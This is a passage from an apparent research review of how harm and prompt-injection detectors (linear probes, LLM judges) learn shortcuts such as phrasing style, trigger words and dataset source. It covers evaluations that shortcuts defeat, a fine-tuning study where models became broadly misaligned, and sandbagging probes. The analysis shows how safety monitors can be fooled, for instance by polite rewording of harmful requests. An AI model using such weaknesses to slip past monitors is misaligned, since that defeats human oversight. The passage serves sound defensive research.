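d*z*₂* / d(*s*₁²) < 0

which means that strengthening feature 1 leaves the trained network less responsive to feature 2. The paper proves that this happens when two features differ in strength and overlap slightly across examples. The proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output is almost linear in its parameters.

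Its best-known experiment trained a network to separate coloured digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour agreed with the label for 90% of the images in one part of the training data, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test data. A normally trained network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test. A network trained on grey images scored 73.0%, close to the 75% ceiling set by deliberate errors in the labels. Colour predicted the label better than digit shape did in training, so the two-feature arithmetic is enough to predict this failure.

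The more specific evidence for starvation comes from adding a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming too confident because of one feature. With the penalty, test accuracy rose to 68.4%. The network still learned the colours, but it had evidently learned the shapes as well. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of every remedy tested, because the experimenters tuned the settings on the test data.

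The paper illustrates the point with a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network can predict every best move in the book by learning to find the arrows. This would do little harm if the network also learned chess, but once it can find the arrows, it has no errors left to learn from.

### When longer training helps

Some shortcuts are temporary. *Bias in Motion*, by Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, derives equations for how a linear classifier changes during training when a spurious feature gets 90% of the examples right and a linear rule gets all of them right. The classifier first aligns with the spurious feature, then gradually moves to the true rule. The time constants of the two stages are 1/(*η*(*v* + Δ)) and 1/(*η*Δ), where *η* is the learning rate, *v* is the strength of the spurious feature, and Δ is the variance of the data within each group.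 In the paper's illustration, *v* is 16 and Δ is 0.1, so the second stage takes about 161 times as long as the first. A developer who stops training when accuracy first levels off could easily end up with a classifier that relies on the shortcut.

This recovery depended on the true rule being perfectly accurate and also linear, so that it was no more complex than the spurious one. Shah and colleagues' networks did not recover when the better features needed a more complicated boundary. More training would not help in the 95% and 85% example either, because following the style is the most accurate rule available there.

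### Fine-tuning on curated data

Most of this theory describes small networks that start from random weights, but safety researchers often fine-tune a language model that already represents a lot about harm, style and other things. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) argue that these models can still learn shortcuts, because gradient updates cannot separate a task from whatever the curators happened to combine with it.

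Gilligan-Lee and colleagues take their main example from Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also began to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. A language model had written the training examples under instructions to hide the vulnerabilities, as a malicious programmer would. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as educational material, the wider misalignment did not appear. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues conclude that the malicious persona was a confound, because it was present in every example of the task.

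They also suggest why a shared property can dominate the update. A persona shared by all the examples pushes the parameters in the same direction each time, while the varied subtopics of a complex task push in different directions and partly cancel out. A blunt style shared by requests about forgery, stalking and phishing would likewise push more consistently than the harms themselves. This argument rests on the assumption that the gradient is a simple sum of a task part and a persona part. The educational version of the experiment is good evidence that framing matters, but it does not test that assumption.

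### Raising the share of examples with a shortcut

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, varied the strength of a confound in the training data for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, both very small models by current standards. The main task was to classify sentences from SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, as positive or negative. In a chosen share of the 2,000 training examples, Singh put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case, and left the rest unchanged.

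When no training examples carried the shortcut, Llama scored 93.2% on unaltered test sentences and Gemma 91.8%. When 99% of the training examples carried it, Llama's score fell to 49.0%, no better than guessing, and Gemma's to 60.2%. Ordinary text is mostly in lower case, so a model that relied only on letter case would tend to classify every unaltered sentence as positive.

The gap between Llama's accuracy on test data with the shortcut and on unaltered data grew most between the 95% and 99% shares. It was 14.4 points at 90%, 17.8 points at 95%, and about 51 points at 99%. One reason may be that, in the two-feature arithmetic, a feature's log-odds weight is 2.20 when it is right 90% of the time, 2.94 at 95%, and 4.60 at 99%. A 99% share also leaves only 20 counterexamples, 1% of 2,000 sentences.

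Singh tested two other shortcuts. One was a prefix that attributed positive sentences to "Speaker 1" and negative ones to "Speaker 2". The other occurs naturally in MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Pairs that share many words are more likely to be labelled "follows". The proposed remedy trains one probe for the task and another for the shortcut, then penalises the model when the two probes' directions align. The table gives accuracy on test data where the shortcut was absent or uninformative, after training on 10,000 examples, 99% of which fitted the shortcut.

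| Shortcut | Llama, normal training | Llama, with penalty | Gemma, normal training | Gemma, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 69.6% | 79.6% | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Shared words | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.3% | 91.3% |
| Speaker prefix | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.2% | 88.0% |

The penalty did not help with the speaker prefix. Singh argues that the models stored the prefix in a direction almost perpendicular to sentiment, so there was no alignment to remove, and that a shortcut stored this way is fairly harmless. The second claim does not fit the results very well. Under normal training the prefix lowered Llama's score by 14.0 points, nearly as much as the 15.0 points for shared words, so low alignment does not reliably mean low risk.

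The gains in the other four comparisons are all exactly 10.0 points, which is a strange coincidence for separate training runs. The main experiments also used a single random seed, so the size of the improvement needs replication. The collapse under a 99% confound is much less surprising, given the theory.

Singh also tried a common method that trains a model once, then gives the examples it got wrong more weight in a second round. For Llama with the capitalisation shortcut, the first round produced only 7 errors in 10,000 examples, so there was almost nothing to reweight. Gradient descent is limited in much the same way, because it has little left to learn from once a shortcut fits the data.

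### Where shortcuts sit in a network

If a shortcut occupied one layer, developers could perhaps retrain or remove that layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for such a layer in image classifiers. They divided each of four network types into six blocks and built hybrid networks in which some blocks were trained on clean images and others on images with a confound. The confounds were a small digit blended into the corner of a picture, the background behind a bird, and the correlation between gender and hair colour in photographs of faces.

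No single block accounted for the loss of accuracy, but early and late blocks contributed in different ways. One kind of hybrid network combined the first five blocks from training on confounded images with a final layer trained on clean ones. These networks made only 12% to 33% of the extra errors that the shortcut caused when the confound was very common. The early blocks must therefore have kept most of the information needed for the real task, while the original final layer made little use of it. The opposite hybrid, with clean early blocks and a final layer trained on confounded images, made almost no extra errors for the digit and background confounds. The final layer seems able to rely on a confound only if the early blocks have learned to emphasise it.

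The networks in these experiments had already trained on a large general image collection, which may be why so much useful information survived. Shah and colleagues' networks started from scratch and never learned the complex features. Fine-tuned language models are closer to the pretrained case, so a confounded safety dataset might leave a model's knowledge of harm largely intact but unused. This is speculative, since Tsoy and Konstantinov tested no language models, and even among image classifiers the location of the confound varied a lot with the dataset and the type of network.

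### Which correlations are spurious

Courtesy and capital letters are plainly irrelevant to the correct label, but alarming vocabulary is not, and researchers disagree about where to draw the line. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They argue that in a language-understanding task, no single feature should carry any information about the label. For two equally common classes this means

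*p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature *x*ᵢ

The word "amazing" predicts a positive film review, but a competent reader knows that it can also follow a negation or be sarcastic. On this view, the correlation reflects which phrases reviewers like to use, and exploiting it is not evidence that a system understands reviews.

They also model how data collection creates such correlations. In the model, a collector draws examples from a perfectly balanced source but rejects an example with probability *r* whenever a certain word appears with the "wrong" label. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the share with the expected label is 1/(2 − *r*). Collecting more data in the same way does not change this share, but it makes the bias easier to detect. If *r* is 0.1, the share is 52.6%. With 100 occurrences of the word, that is only about half a standard error from 50%, too small a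 difference to detect. With 10,000 occurrences, it is more than five standard errors.

Applying a test of this kind to SNLI, another dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, revealed far more biased words than earlier studies had found, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "near". A model trained on SNLI gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability, depending on the label, when shown a single word strongly associated with that label than when shown a weakly associated one. Small biases in common words do affect models, so the "of", "and" and "the" among WildGuard's markers of harm may affect them too.

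Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this standard treats two very different kinds of correlation alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive review. But a reviewer could easily dislike pizza, and would hardly use "amazing" as an insult. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the sentiment the same, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein's criterion, counterfactual invariance, requires the correct label to stay the same when only the feature changes, which matches the editing test for surface features. A feature that passes this test and still predicts the label is a real threat. "Pizza" is such a feature, but "amazing" is not, because changing it can change the correct label.

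He also shows how unnatural a dataset would have to be to pass Gardner and colleagues' test. In a toy grammar with sentences like "the pizza was delicious", half of all positive reviews would have to take the form "the pizza wasn't disappointing", among other conditions, for no part of the sentence to predict the sentiment. A larger grammar adds more such conditions, so almost any natural dataset will fail the test, including many with no bias in any ordinary sense.

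In a safety dataset with equal classes, exactly half of the requests containing the word "bomb" should be harmful by Gardner and colleagues' standard. If collectors starting from that balance throw out four in five of the harmless ones, perhaps because they seem out of place among recipes and homework, 83% of the remaining requests that mention bombs will be harmful. The word's log-odds weight is then ln 5, or 1.61, almost as large as that of the 85% harm cue. Collectors would have to add harmless questions to restore the balance, such as ones about bomb disposal, wartime raids and the bomb calorimeters that measure the energy in food.

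By Eisenstein's test, however, the correlation between "bomb" and the harmful label is not spurious, because changing "How do I build a bomb?" to "How do I build a shelf?" changes the correct label. The same is true of "amazing", but not of "please" or "pizza", which can be replaced without changing the correct label. Replacing "bomb" does not always change the label, though. "Which museum has a bomb from 1944?" is as harmless as the same question about a helmet.

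*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that neither principle fits features that the label really depends on, and that such features are common in language tasks. For example, a model should not ignore the word "bomb", because many harmful requests would be harmless without it, but it should not rely on the word alone, because its presence does not make a request harmful.

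*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two kinds of test that can separate these errors. An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as adding "please" to a request, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest edit that changes the correct label, such as replacing "build" with "defuse", and checks that the prediction changes too. A classifier that flags every mention of a bomb would pass the invariance test but fail the sensitivity test.

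Which standard to use depends on the purpose, and Gardner and colleagues accept that cues like "amazing" are useful if accuracy is the only goal. For a filter that handles real traffic, "bomb" is legitimate evidence. The stricter standard is more appropriate for a warmup evaluation, which should show whether a method acts on harm. Eisenstein is right that dataset statistics alone are not enough to identify which cues are legitimate. "Please" and "bomb" can predict the label equally well, and only someone who knows what makes a request dangerous can tell that "bomb" is the one that matters.

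## What harm detectors learn from confounded data

Harm detectors usually score almost perfectly on new examples from the datasets they were trained on, and much worse on other datasets. Fomin measured the difference on the 18 datasets mentioned earlier, which contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in something an AI agent reads, such as an email). After he merged two datasets that shared a format, there were 17, of which six are entirely malicious, five entirely benign and six mixed.

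His main detector was a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the prompt. He first used five-fold cross-validation, which randomly splits all the prompts into five parts and tests each part with a probe trained on the other four. He then held out one whole dataset at a time and trained on the rest.

| Model | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC on unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
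| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a harmful one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The loss varied widely across datasets. On SafeGuard, accuracy was 97.9% when the probe had trained on other prompts from the same dataset and 96.7% when it had not. On Jayavibhav, another mixed dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. When HarmBench was held out, the probe caught only 42.8% of its requests, even though the training data still included AdvBench, a rather similar collection. Results on one model were also a poor guide to results on another. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the injections in the InjecAgent dataset, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

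A prompt's source dataset is easy to recognise, and if that dataset contains only one class, the source determines the label. But this can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, which also averaged 12.5 points on five of the six mixed datasets, where the source isn't enough to label a prompt. (The sixth is 95% malicious, so it is nearly a single-class dataset.) On those five, the probe must have relied on something more specific that didn't carry over, such as how harmful and harmless prompts are worded in each dataset.

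Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap. A new dataset often brings a new kind of attack. Mosscap, for example, consists entirely of attempts to make a model reveal a password, and a probe that had learned a lot about other attacks could still fail on it. The AUROC on unseen datasets also pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may not match. The best cut-off score ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another, so some of the apparent misranking may come from differences in scale between probes.

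Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. This matters more for his comparisons with other companies' products than for the gap. It gives little reason to doubt the gap, since the gap makes his own detector look worse.

### Features that depend on one dataset

To see which features caused trouble, Fomin looked at how much each feature's weight in the detector depended on any one dataset. Let *w* be a feature's weight when the detector trains on everything, and *w*(−*i*) its weight when dataset *i* is left out. The feature's retention score is

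*r* = min over *i* of *w*(−*i*) / *w*

A score near 1 means no single dataset is responsible for the weight. A score near 0 means the weight almost disappears without one particular dataset, and a negative score means the weight changes sign without that dataset. Here is an invented example with datasets A, B and C.

| Feature | Full weight | Without A | Without B | Without C | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
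| Names a weapon | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.90 |
| Has an email header | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.20 |
| Is a blunt command | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

Dataset B accounts for almost all of the email header's ability to predict harm, perhaps because B's attacks all arrive by email. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its score is below 0.5. Among each model's 50 sparse features with the largest weights, he found 14 shortcuts (28%) for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. The Llama figure would be 14% with a threshold of 0.3 and 56% with a threshold of 0.7, so the exact share doesn't mean much.

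Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were at least 1.5 times as common in malicious prompts as in benign ones. Someone who compared only these frequencies would have taken the six for good signs of harm. One of the six kept only 3% of its weight when Jayavibhav was left out.

The score measures dependence on a single dataset, which is related to relevance but not the same. The blunt command in the table scores high because the harmful prompts in all three datasets are blunt, but bluntness is still a confound. A relevant feature can also be mistaken for a shortcut if it depends on one dataset. Six of Llama's shortcuts depended on Mosscap, which was almost the only source of password attacks, so some could be genuine signs of such an attack. They could also be signs of the system prompt, which is identical in every Mosscap example.

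Removing all 14 shortcuts only lowered the average AUROC on the mixed datasets, each held out in turn, from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin thinks other features made up for the missing ones, and he does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. This seems right to me, since only 14 of 131,072 features were removed. If many features each carry a little information about the source, removing a few of the strongest will have little effect. But the result could look the same if shortcuts played only a small part.

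### Sentence patterns and trigger words

A drop in performance on unseen datasets doesn't show which cues a detector used. In *False Sense of Security* (Findings of the ACL, July 2026), Wang and colleagues tried to isolate the cues by editing the test prompts. They took up to 500 prompts from each dataset and trained probes on the last layer of seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were over 98% accurate on test prompts from the training datasets. The naive Bayes classifier described earlier did almost as well on most of the same pairs. The usual test could therefore hardly tell the two methods apart, though this doesn't prove that the probes also count words.

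They then trained probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The test prompts came from three other datasets. The table gives the share of these test prompts that the probe flagged as harmful, for the largest model in each family.

| Harmful training set | Model | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
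|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | Gemma-3 27B | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| BeaverTailsEval | Llama-3.1 70B | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| BeaverTailsEval | Qwen2.5 72B | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | Gemma-3 27B | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | Llama-3.1 70B | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | Qwen2.5 72B | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

Several of these probes flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. With ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful training set, six of the seven models flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. An overly strict threshold would have lowered both rates, but the rate for harmful prompts should still have been higher. One guess that fits these results is that the probes learned to treat questions as harmful and commands as safe, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while the prompts in Alpaca, HarmBench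 and AdvBench are mostly commands. This would be the reverse of the pattern in WildGuard's training data.

The next experiment tested sentence patterns. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase these cleaned prompts to change the sentence pattern. A good detector should flag neither version. The probes in this table used Alpaca as their harmless training data.

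| Model | Test set | Original, flagged | Cleaned, flagged | Cleaned and paraphrased, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

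The middle result is the most convincing part of the paper. The probes still classified most prompts as harmful after their harmful content was removed, which is hard to explain unless the probes relied heavily on something else. However, the cleaning itself may have made the prompts look unlike Alpaca. Wang and colleagues asked for replacement words that resembled the originals in sound or form, which can produce odd sentences. Their own example turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes".

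The test for trigger words used the safe part of XSTest, which contains harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions as harmful.

Neither the choice of layer nor the language model's safety training seems to explain the failures. Probes on the first and middle layers also did badly on unseen data. Raw models gave similar results to models trained to follow instructions. For example, accuracy on AdvBench was 33.1% with the raw Gemma model and 34.2% with the trained one.

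Other studies with closely matched controls have broadly similar findings. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, compared harmful requests with harmless ones of the same topic and form, and describes probes as risk detectors that cannot judge context. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from tests of one model on one benchmark, using a probe for attacks on an agent that operates a computer. Its controls did not support the claim that the probe detected malicious content, but they did not rule out that it partly did.

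### Deleting the predictive words

*The Illusion of Intent* (ICML 2026) tested whether its probes relied on trigger words. The probes had an AUROC of 1.0 on the original prompts, but deleting the words that best predicted the label lowered the AUROC to below 0.10 on several language models.

An AUROC of 0.10 means that a random harmful prompt outranks a random harmless one only 10% of the time. A probe with no useful information left would score about 0.5. Reversing this probe's scores would give a detector with an AUROC of 0.90. The remaining text therefore still separated the two classes very well, but the probe usually ranked harmless prompts as more harmful than harmful ones.

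A linear probe can produce a reversal like this when its features have weights of opposite sign. Suppose it adds 6 points for a trigger word and subtracts 2 for some other feature, and every harmful prompt has both while the harmless prompts have neither. Harmful prompts score 4 and harmless ones score 0, so the AUROC is 1.0. Removing the trigger words lowers the harmful prompts to −2 and leaves the harmless ones at 0, so the AUROC falls to 0. The probe could have learned the negative weight in training because it helped correct for harmless prompts that contained a trigger word.

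Deleting predictive words can also damage the two classes unequally. If those words occur mostly in harmful prompts, deletion leaves broken sentences there but few in the harmless prompts, and a probe may then respond to the broken sentences.

The ablation shows that the original ranking depended on the deleted words. It is weaker evidence that the probe had no access to intent, because deleting words can delete the harm. "How do I build a bomb?" becomes "How do I build a?", which a perfect judge of intent would no longer call harmful, so that judge's AUROC would also fall to around 0.5. The ablation also doesn't show that the activations lack information about intent, since a new probe trained on the shortened prompts might find some. The paper's subtitle calls probes "sophisticated keyword counters", which is a stronger claim than this one experiment can support.

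The paper's second test is better suited to the question, because its harmful and harmless prompts share vocabulary and differ only in intent. Standard probes also showed weaknesses on this test. The paper proposes training on such pairs, and describes its trial of the idea as a preliminary pilot.

The study *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found smaller effects from a similar operation. It removed the passages that revealed a model's behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, and probe AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points. It looked at sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) rather than harmful requests, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable. Still, losing textual cues evidently does not always cause a near-total reversal in a probe.

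### A network that has barely trained

Maruyama and Pace tested how well a language model's activations separated harmful prompts from harmless ones at 39 points in its training, starting before it had learned anything. The model was Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released intermediate versions. The harmful prompts came from seven categories of BeaverTails, with up to 1,000 training prompts and 150 test prompts in each, and the harmless prompts came from Alpaca. For each version of the model, they averaged the activations for each class, drew a line from the harmless average to the harmful one, and scored test prompts by their position along it.

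The AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher for the earliest versions of the model, including those near initialisation, and stayed close to the maximum throughout. The researchers had expected it to rise as the model learned.

Before training, a network's weights are random, so they contain no information about harm, but its activations still depend on the words in the prompt. Each word piece has its own starting vector, and random layers mix these vectors without erasing the differences between them. A direction fitted to these activations can therefore work as a rough weighted word count. The untrained network is a good control because it matches the real detector in size, number of activations and fitting procedure, and lacks only the training. If a direction fitted to the untrained network scores 0.9, a score of 0.9 or slightly more from the trained model is not evidence that the model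 represents harm.

The result means that a model can separate BeaverTails from Alpaca without understanding either. The cues were not necessarily all spurious, since the words the model picks up may include relevant ones like "bomb".

When Maruyama and Pace shuffled the labels of the training prompts, the AUROC averaged 0.512 over 20 runs, so the procedure does not favour high scores on average. With later versions of the model, however, the scores varied so widely between runs that a single run could score high or low by chance. When they tested for truthfulness instead of harm, using statements about cities, the AUROC started much lower and rose gradually. True and false statements about cities probably use nearly the same words, so an untrained network would have little to distinguish them by.

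They also had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary. On the rewritten prompts, AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the earliest versions of the model, but it rose over training and was high again by the end. This suggests that the finished model represents something about harm beyond the vocabulary of the training prompts. However, the rewriting may have introduced another confound, because only the instructions for the harmful prompts asked for the same average length and punctuation as the training set.

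Finally, they reused the edited prompts from *False Sense of Security*. The untrained network scored much closer to chance, at about 0.5 to 0.7, when separating the original harmful prompts from their cleaned versions. When the paraphrased versions were the harmless class, high scores returned early in training, because paraphrasing only one class had created a new difference in form that worked as a shortcut. This affects how to read the table above. Wang and colleagues concluded from the recovery on paraphrased prompts that the probes had relied on sentence patterns. The probes may instead have responded to a similarity between GPT-4o's writing and Alpaca, which a language model also wrote. The high rate of false alarms on the cleaned prompts does not depend on the paraphrasing.

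The work on Olmo is an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong. The forum's automated screening rejected it, and it has not been peer reviewed. Many of its numbers are approximate. But its code is public, and the central result is easy to check.

### What carries over to new data

Even so, harm detectors probably learn more than shortcuts. An AUROC of 0.83 to 0.92 on unseen datasets is well above the 0.5 expected by chance, and the Llama probe ranked more than nine in ten pairs correctly. Some of this success may come from confounds that the datasets share, just as patient positioning may have helped the X-ray networks in Valencia. A word-count baseline on the same held-out datasets would give a better idea of how much, but shared confounds are unlikely to explain all of it because the datasets word their prompts so differently.

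A detector that relies on vocabulary will also work on any dataset where dangerous requests contain dangerous words, but it will raise false alarms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that probes often flagged harmless prompts with sensitive biological terms, which would be a serious nuisance for a working biologist. The same paper has evidence that probes can still work after large changes to the surface of a text. Probes trained on ordinary models reached an AUROC of up to 0.9885 when applied to models fine-tuned to communicate in letter-substitution ciphers, which would disguise familiar trigger words.

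*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) reports a result that appears to contradict the trigger-word findings, but differences between its data sources could explain it. Its method measures how far a prompt's activations point away from those of ordinary prompts. On all six models tested, the method separated harmful prompts from XSTest's alarming but harmless ones with an AUROC of 1.000. A method that responded only to alarming words should have confused the two. But the harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources, and XSTest's hand-written questions have a recognisable form. Perfect separation on every model, including small ones without safety training, is about what one would expect if the sources were easy to tell apart. The result is compatible with real detection of intent, but it is not strong evidence for it.

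Changing how a probe reads the model provides better evidence. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction after each prompt asking the model to classify the prompt as malicious or benign, then read the activations at the end of the instruction. They again tested on unseen datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUROC rose by 3.8 points, and the HarmBench score rose from 81 to 91. The average gain was 3.2 points for Gemma-4-12B and only 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B, which was already near the maximum.

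Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked almost as well, with a gain of 3.6 points for Llama, while adding an unrelated fact about the ocean did not help. So the improvement does not come from attack vocabulary in the instruction. The model's activations seem to contain more transferable information than an ordinary probe extracts, and asking the model to classify seems to bring some of it out. David and Fomin do not claim that the improved probe detects harm as such.

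### Language models as judges

The simplest way to detect harm with a language model is to prompt it to classify the text. Wang and colleagues did this with three of the models whose probes had failed, and the models classified between 96.5% and 100% of prompts correctly on each of four datasets. They conclude that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use this understanding.

The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is incomplete. A judge that only detected alarming words would also do well on the four datasets used, Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The cleaned prompts and XSTest, where the probes did badly, would have been more informative tests. AdvBench and HarmBench were also public before the models were released, so the models' training data may include them.

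*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compares general models with specialised detectors more broadly. Its benchmark, BELLS, has 990 direct prompts, ranging from benign to harmful, and over 5,000 disguised versions of them. The harmful prompts cover 11 categories. The overall score combines detection of direct and disguised harm with the rate of false alarms. The last two columns give detection rates for direct requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for those in the "expert advice" category.

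| System | Type | BELLS score | False alarms | Weapons requests caught | Expert-advice requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 0.926 | 1.5% | 100% | 30.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 0.890 | 6.2% | 100% | 20.0% |
| Mistral Large | General | 0.825 | 10.6% | 100% | 30.0% |
| NeMo | Specialised | 0.820 | 18.9% | 100% | 26.7% |
| Lakera | Specialised | 0.810 | 10.1% | 63.3% | 43.3% |
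| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.700 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 0.646 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All six general models scored higher than all five specialised systems, though the gap between Mistral Large and NeMo is far smaller than the margin of error. NeMo also relies on a language model, since it sends prompts to GPT-3.5 with detailed instructions. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard recognised some elaborate jailbreaks but missed nearly all of the direct requests. Mariaccia and colleagues see this as a sign that the two systems had learned the form of known attacks. The misses also partly reflect purpose, because Prompt Guard is designed to detect attempts at manipulation.

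GPT-4's lead needs some caution because its low rate of false alarms may partly reflect agreement with its own labels. GPT-4 made the first classification of the prompts, and people then checked the borderline and harmful ones. Mariaccia and colleagues kept a separate evaluation set to limit this problem. The other general models did well without this advantage. All of these systems are now old, and none of the specialised ones was a probe.

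Fomin compared a judge with a probe, both using Llama-3.1-8B. He set the probe's threshold so that both had a false-alarm rate of 4.4%, and tested the probe only on datasets not used to train it.

| Type of attack | Caught by the judge | Caught by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 85.8% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Instructions hidden in emails and other material | 7.1% | 64.9% |
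| Instructions hidden in tool outputs | 21.5% | 94.5% |
| Password extraction | 31.8% | 63.4% |

The judge transferred better to plain harmful requests, the case closest to most labelled harmful subsets. It was much worse at finding hidden instructions, perhaps because a hidden instruction is often harmless in itself and malicious only because of where it appears.

The wording of the judge's prompt also had a large effect. In a smaller test of hidden instructions, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of them across four versions of the prompt. The version that caught 93% told the model to act as a security analyst. It also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one of the benchmarks, so a judge, too, can apparently mistake a text's format for a sign of attack.

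## How shortcuts defeat a warmup evaluation

A method that relies on a shortcut can pass a warmup evaluation because the test examples usually come from the same sources as the training examples. Suppose that every harmful example is blunt and every standard one is polite. The failure then takes four steps:

1. A researcher gives the method both sets of text, with their labels.
2. The method learns to treat blunt text differently from polite text, which fits every label.
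3. The researcher tests it on held-out examples from the same two sources. The harmful ones are blunt and the standard ones are polite, so it handles almost all of them correctly and passes.
4. The researcher applies it to data in which nobody has labelled the harm. Polite harmful text gets through, and the method suppresses harmless text that happens to be blunt.

The next table shows each combination of harm and style. "Acts" means the method treats the text as harmful, for example by removing or flagging it.

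| | Harmful-set style | Standard style |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "Forge a doctor's note." A method that learned harm acts, and so does one that learned style. | "Could you please forge a doctor's note for me?" Only a method that learned harm acts. |
| Harmless | "Request a doctor's note." Only a method that learned style acts. | "Could you please help me request a doctor's note?" Neither method acts. |

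The two methods behave identically in the top-left and bottom-right cells, which are the only ones the warmup evaluation contains. They differ in the other two. Let *r* be the share of texts in a cell on which a method acts. The warmup evaluation measures one difference:

*D* = *r*(harmful, blunt) − *r*(harmless, polite)

Let *H* be the average change in *r* when harm changes and style stays the same, and *S* the average change when style changes and harm stays the same:

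*H* = ½[*r*(harmful, blunt) − *r*(harmless, blunt)] + ½[*r*(harmful, polite) − *r*(harmless, polite)]

*S* = ½[*r*(harmful, blunt) − *r*(harmful, polite)] + ½[*r*(harmless, blunt) − *r*(harmless, polite)]

Adding these gives *D* = *H* + *S*, so the warmup evaluation measures the sum of the two effects and cannot separate them. Here are two invented methods with the same *D*.

| Method | Harmful, blunt | Harmful, polite | Harmless, blunt | Harmless, polite | *D* | *H* | *S* |
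|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 10% | 5% | 85 points | 80 points | 5 points |
| B | 90% | 10% | 85% | 5% | 85 points | 5 points | 80 points |

Real datasets usually have a few examples in the off-diagonal cells, but an overall score doesn't show how the classifier performs on them. In the earlier two-feature example, the classifier scored 95% while missing every harmful text in standard style. Reporting that cell separately would help, but it may have too few examples for a precise estimate. If 5% of 400 harmful test examples are polite, that is only 20, and catching 10 of them would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%.

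The other half of the evaluation checks that ordinary performance has not degraded. If its test texts are in standard style, it also misses the shortcut. Method B would pass it easily, even though it suppresses 85% of blunt harmless requests.

Methods differ in when the shortcut can arise. A filter that deletes the labelled examples doesn't need to recognise anything during the warmup evaluation, so the shortcut can arise only later, when a classifier has to supply the labels. Methods that learn from the labelled text, or search for more text like it, can pick up the shortcut during the warmup evaluation.

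### Finding unsafe training examples

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran a test first with one of the off-diagonal cells missing, then with it filled in. Their benchmark evaluates data attribution methods, which estimate how much each training example influenced a model's outputs. One task is to find a few unsafe conversations hidden in a fine-tuning set.

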